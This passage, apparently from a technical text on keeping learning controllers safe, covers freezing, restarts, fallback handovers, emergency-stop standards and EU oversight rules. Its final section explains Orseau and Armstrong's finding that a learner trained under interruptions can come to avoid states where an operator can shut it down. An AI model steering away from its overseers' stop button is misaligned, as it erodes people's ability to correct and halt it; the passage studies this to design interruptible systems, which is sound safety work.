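Freezing works against drift if it is done early. In the bare model from the first section, the loop settles if the gain is frozen at 1.9 but not if it is frozen at 2.1. Freezing during a burst is worse than doing nothing, because continued learning would end the burst. In the earlier drift example, freezing at *b̂* = −0.1 would keep the pole at +20. On the X-15-3, freezing during the final dive would have kept a gain that was already too high.

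Restoring earlier settings removes a bad value, but the saved copy has to suit the plant as it is now. Settings saved while an aircraft was flying in thin air would be dangerous in a dive towards denser air. A recent copy may also contain most of the drift. In the Rohrs experiment with a constant disturbance, the feedback strength was already 14.4 five minutes before it reached the dangerous level of about 17. If engineers restored a copy saved at that point and let learning continue under the same disturbance, they would delay the instability by five minutes.

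A handover can jolt the plant if the two controllers' outputs differ. Suppose the learner's output is 0.8 and the fallback's is −0.3, the sum of −0.4 from the present error and 0.1 from its running total of past errors. Switching would move the actuator by 1.1 at once. Engineers can instead set the running total's contribution to 1.2, so that the fallback also starts at 0.8 and changes gradually from there. They can also fade from one output to the other, which the F/A-18 had logic to do.

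A smooth handover takes time, however, so an instant switch is better when the plant is close to its last recoverable state, despite the jolt. In the unstable example, if the learner is applying *u* = 1 and the system fades the input evenly to *u* = −1 over one second, the fade must begin before *x* reaches 0.26. An instant switch would work at any value below 1.

Cutting power works for a machine that comes to rest by itself, such as a conveyor belt. In the unstable example, setting *u* = 0 lets *x* grow from 0.1 to 1 in 2.3 seconds, and restoring the power after that doesn't help. Many fighter aircraft are unstable by design and fly only because a computer keeps moving their control surfaces, so cutting power to those surfaces is unsafe. A robot arm that holds a weight needs brakes before its power can be cut safely.

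A restart clears queues, running totals and the states of recurrent networks. It can also repair faults that a fallback can't handle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects the plant only against faults in the complex controller. If both controllers run on one computer and its operating system crashes, the fallback stops too.

Nothing controls the plant while the computer restarts, so safety depends as much on what the actuator does without commands as on how long the restart takes. In the example, if the actuator returns to zero, a 0.5-second restart is safe when *x* is below 0.61, and a 2-second restart is safe when *x* is below 0.14. If the actuator stays at its last command of 1, the limit for a 0.5-second restart falls to 0.21, and a 2-second restart is never safe.

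### When a restart brings the loop back

A restart ends a self-sustaining loop only if it clears whatever sustains the loop. Learned settings usually survive a restart because the software saves them so that the machine doesn't have to relearn them.

Suppose the learner in the Rohrs experiment shuts down with a feedback strength of 16.9 and reloads this value when it restarts. The measured output looks calm, as it did before. With the disturbance still present, the strength passes 17 about 14 seconds later and the loop becomes unstable again. An operator could easily mistake this for a new fault.

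The loop also returns after a restart in the Hebbian unit whose self-connection had grown to 3. The restart resets the unit's state to 0 but reloads the connection, so the first mildly positive command traps the unit in its upper state again. Restoring a reinforcement learner's old policy may not be enough either, because the learner may go on training on records from the bad policy or copy its targets from a diverged value network. A language-model agent has the same problem if the restart reloads the conversation that contains the loop.

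Sometimes the cause is outside the controller. A restarted server fails again if clients resend their requests at once, so operators also shed load.

A safer restart loads settings that engineers have verified, with learning switched off. The operator then runs a command-response test before switching learning back on. The failed settings are worth keeping for diagnosis, stored where the controller can't load them automatically.

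### Emergency stops and the law

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three ways of stopping:

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses actuator power immediately | A small fan coasts to rest |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control and then loses power | A robot arm slows down, applies its brakes and switches off |
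| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | A robot arm holds its position between jobs |

ISO 13850, a separate standard, requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. This is a problem for a machine that needs active control to stay upright. A two-legged robot falls over in a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, it could sit down first, but only if the controller for sitting down is still working. If that controller is the learner, the emergency stop depends on the part that may have failed, so a verified fallback controller should handle the sitting manoeuvre instead.

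Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people responsible must be able to intervene or to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A button that only ends the program would not satisfy the article if the plant were still dangerous with the program stopped. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, this one applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

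The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, requires most machines to have an emergency stop that ends the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Machines are exempt if an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it may permit a restart but must not cause one.

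For machines whose behaviour evolves by itself, the regulation also requires that people be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. It forbids changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes made while the machine learns. This rule comes closer to preventing a runaway than a stop button does, but the manufacturer still has to work out which settings are hazardous. The Rohrs experiment shows how hard that can be to tell from the output.

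### What interruptions teach a learner

If a learner keeps training while people interrupt it, the interruptions may change the task it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Bringing boxes in then earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers still want the boxes brought in.

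Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. In a small example from their proof, the discount is 0.5 and the agent starts in a state with two actions. Action *b* earns 0.9 and leaves the agent there, so repeating it forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Action *a* earns 1 and leads to a second state, where *a* earns 1 again. Repeating *a* is worth 2, so it is the better choice. But in the second state, an operator interrupts the agent half the time and forces it to take *b*, which earns 0 there.

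Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the value of each action, and they differ in one term:

- Q-learning's target is the reward plus γ times the value of the *best* next action.
- Sarsa's target is the reward plus γ times the value of the action *actually taken* next.

With the correct uninterrupted values, *a* is worth 2 in the second state and *b* is worth 1. Q-learning's target for *a* in the first state is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, with or without an interruption. Sarsa's target is 2 without an interruption and 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 with one, which averages 1.75. Because this is below the 1.8 for *b* in the first state, Sarsa comes to prefer *b*, and the agent never again enters the state where the operator can interrupt it, even though nothing in the learning rule refers to the operator or the button.

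Safe Sarsa repairs the problem with a small change to the update rule. When someone forces an action, the update ignores it and uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy. Orseau and Armstrong note that deleting interrupted episodes from the data instead can introduce a different bias.

Their guarantee is unsuitable for an emergency stop because it allows the agent to ignore some presses of the button, at a rate that falls towards zero. If interruptions always succeeded, the agent might never explore what lies beyond them. Under one permitted schedule, the agent would still ignore about 7 per cent of presses after a million steps. An emergency stop has to work every time, even if that leaves gaps in what the agent learns.

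The proof for Q-learning also assumes a separate table entry for every state and action. Deep networks have no such table, so the mix of data matters, as in the two-state example from the reinforcement-learning section. If interruptions removed most updates of the second state, the estimates could diverge even though the remaining updates still used Q-learning's targets. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can be made safe in the same sense.

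While a fallback controller flies the aircraft, the adaptive learner's commands don't reach the actuator. If the learner keeps updating as though they did, it will attribute the aircraft's response to the wrong settings, much as it would during saturation. Engineers can pause learning until the learner is back in control, or give it the commands the actuator received.
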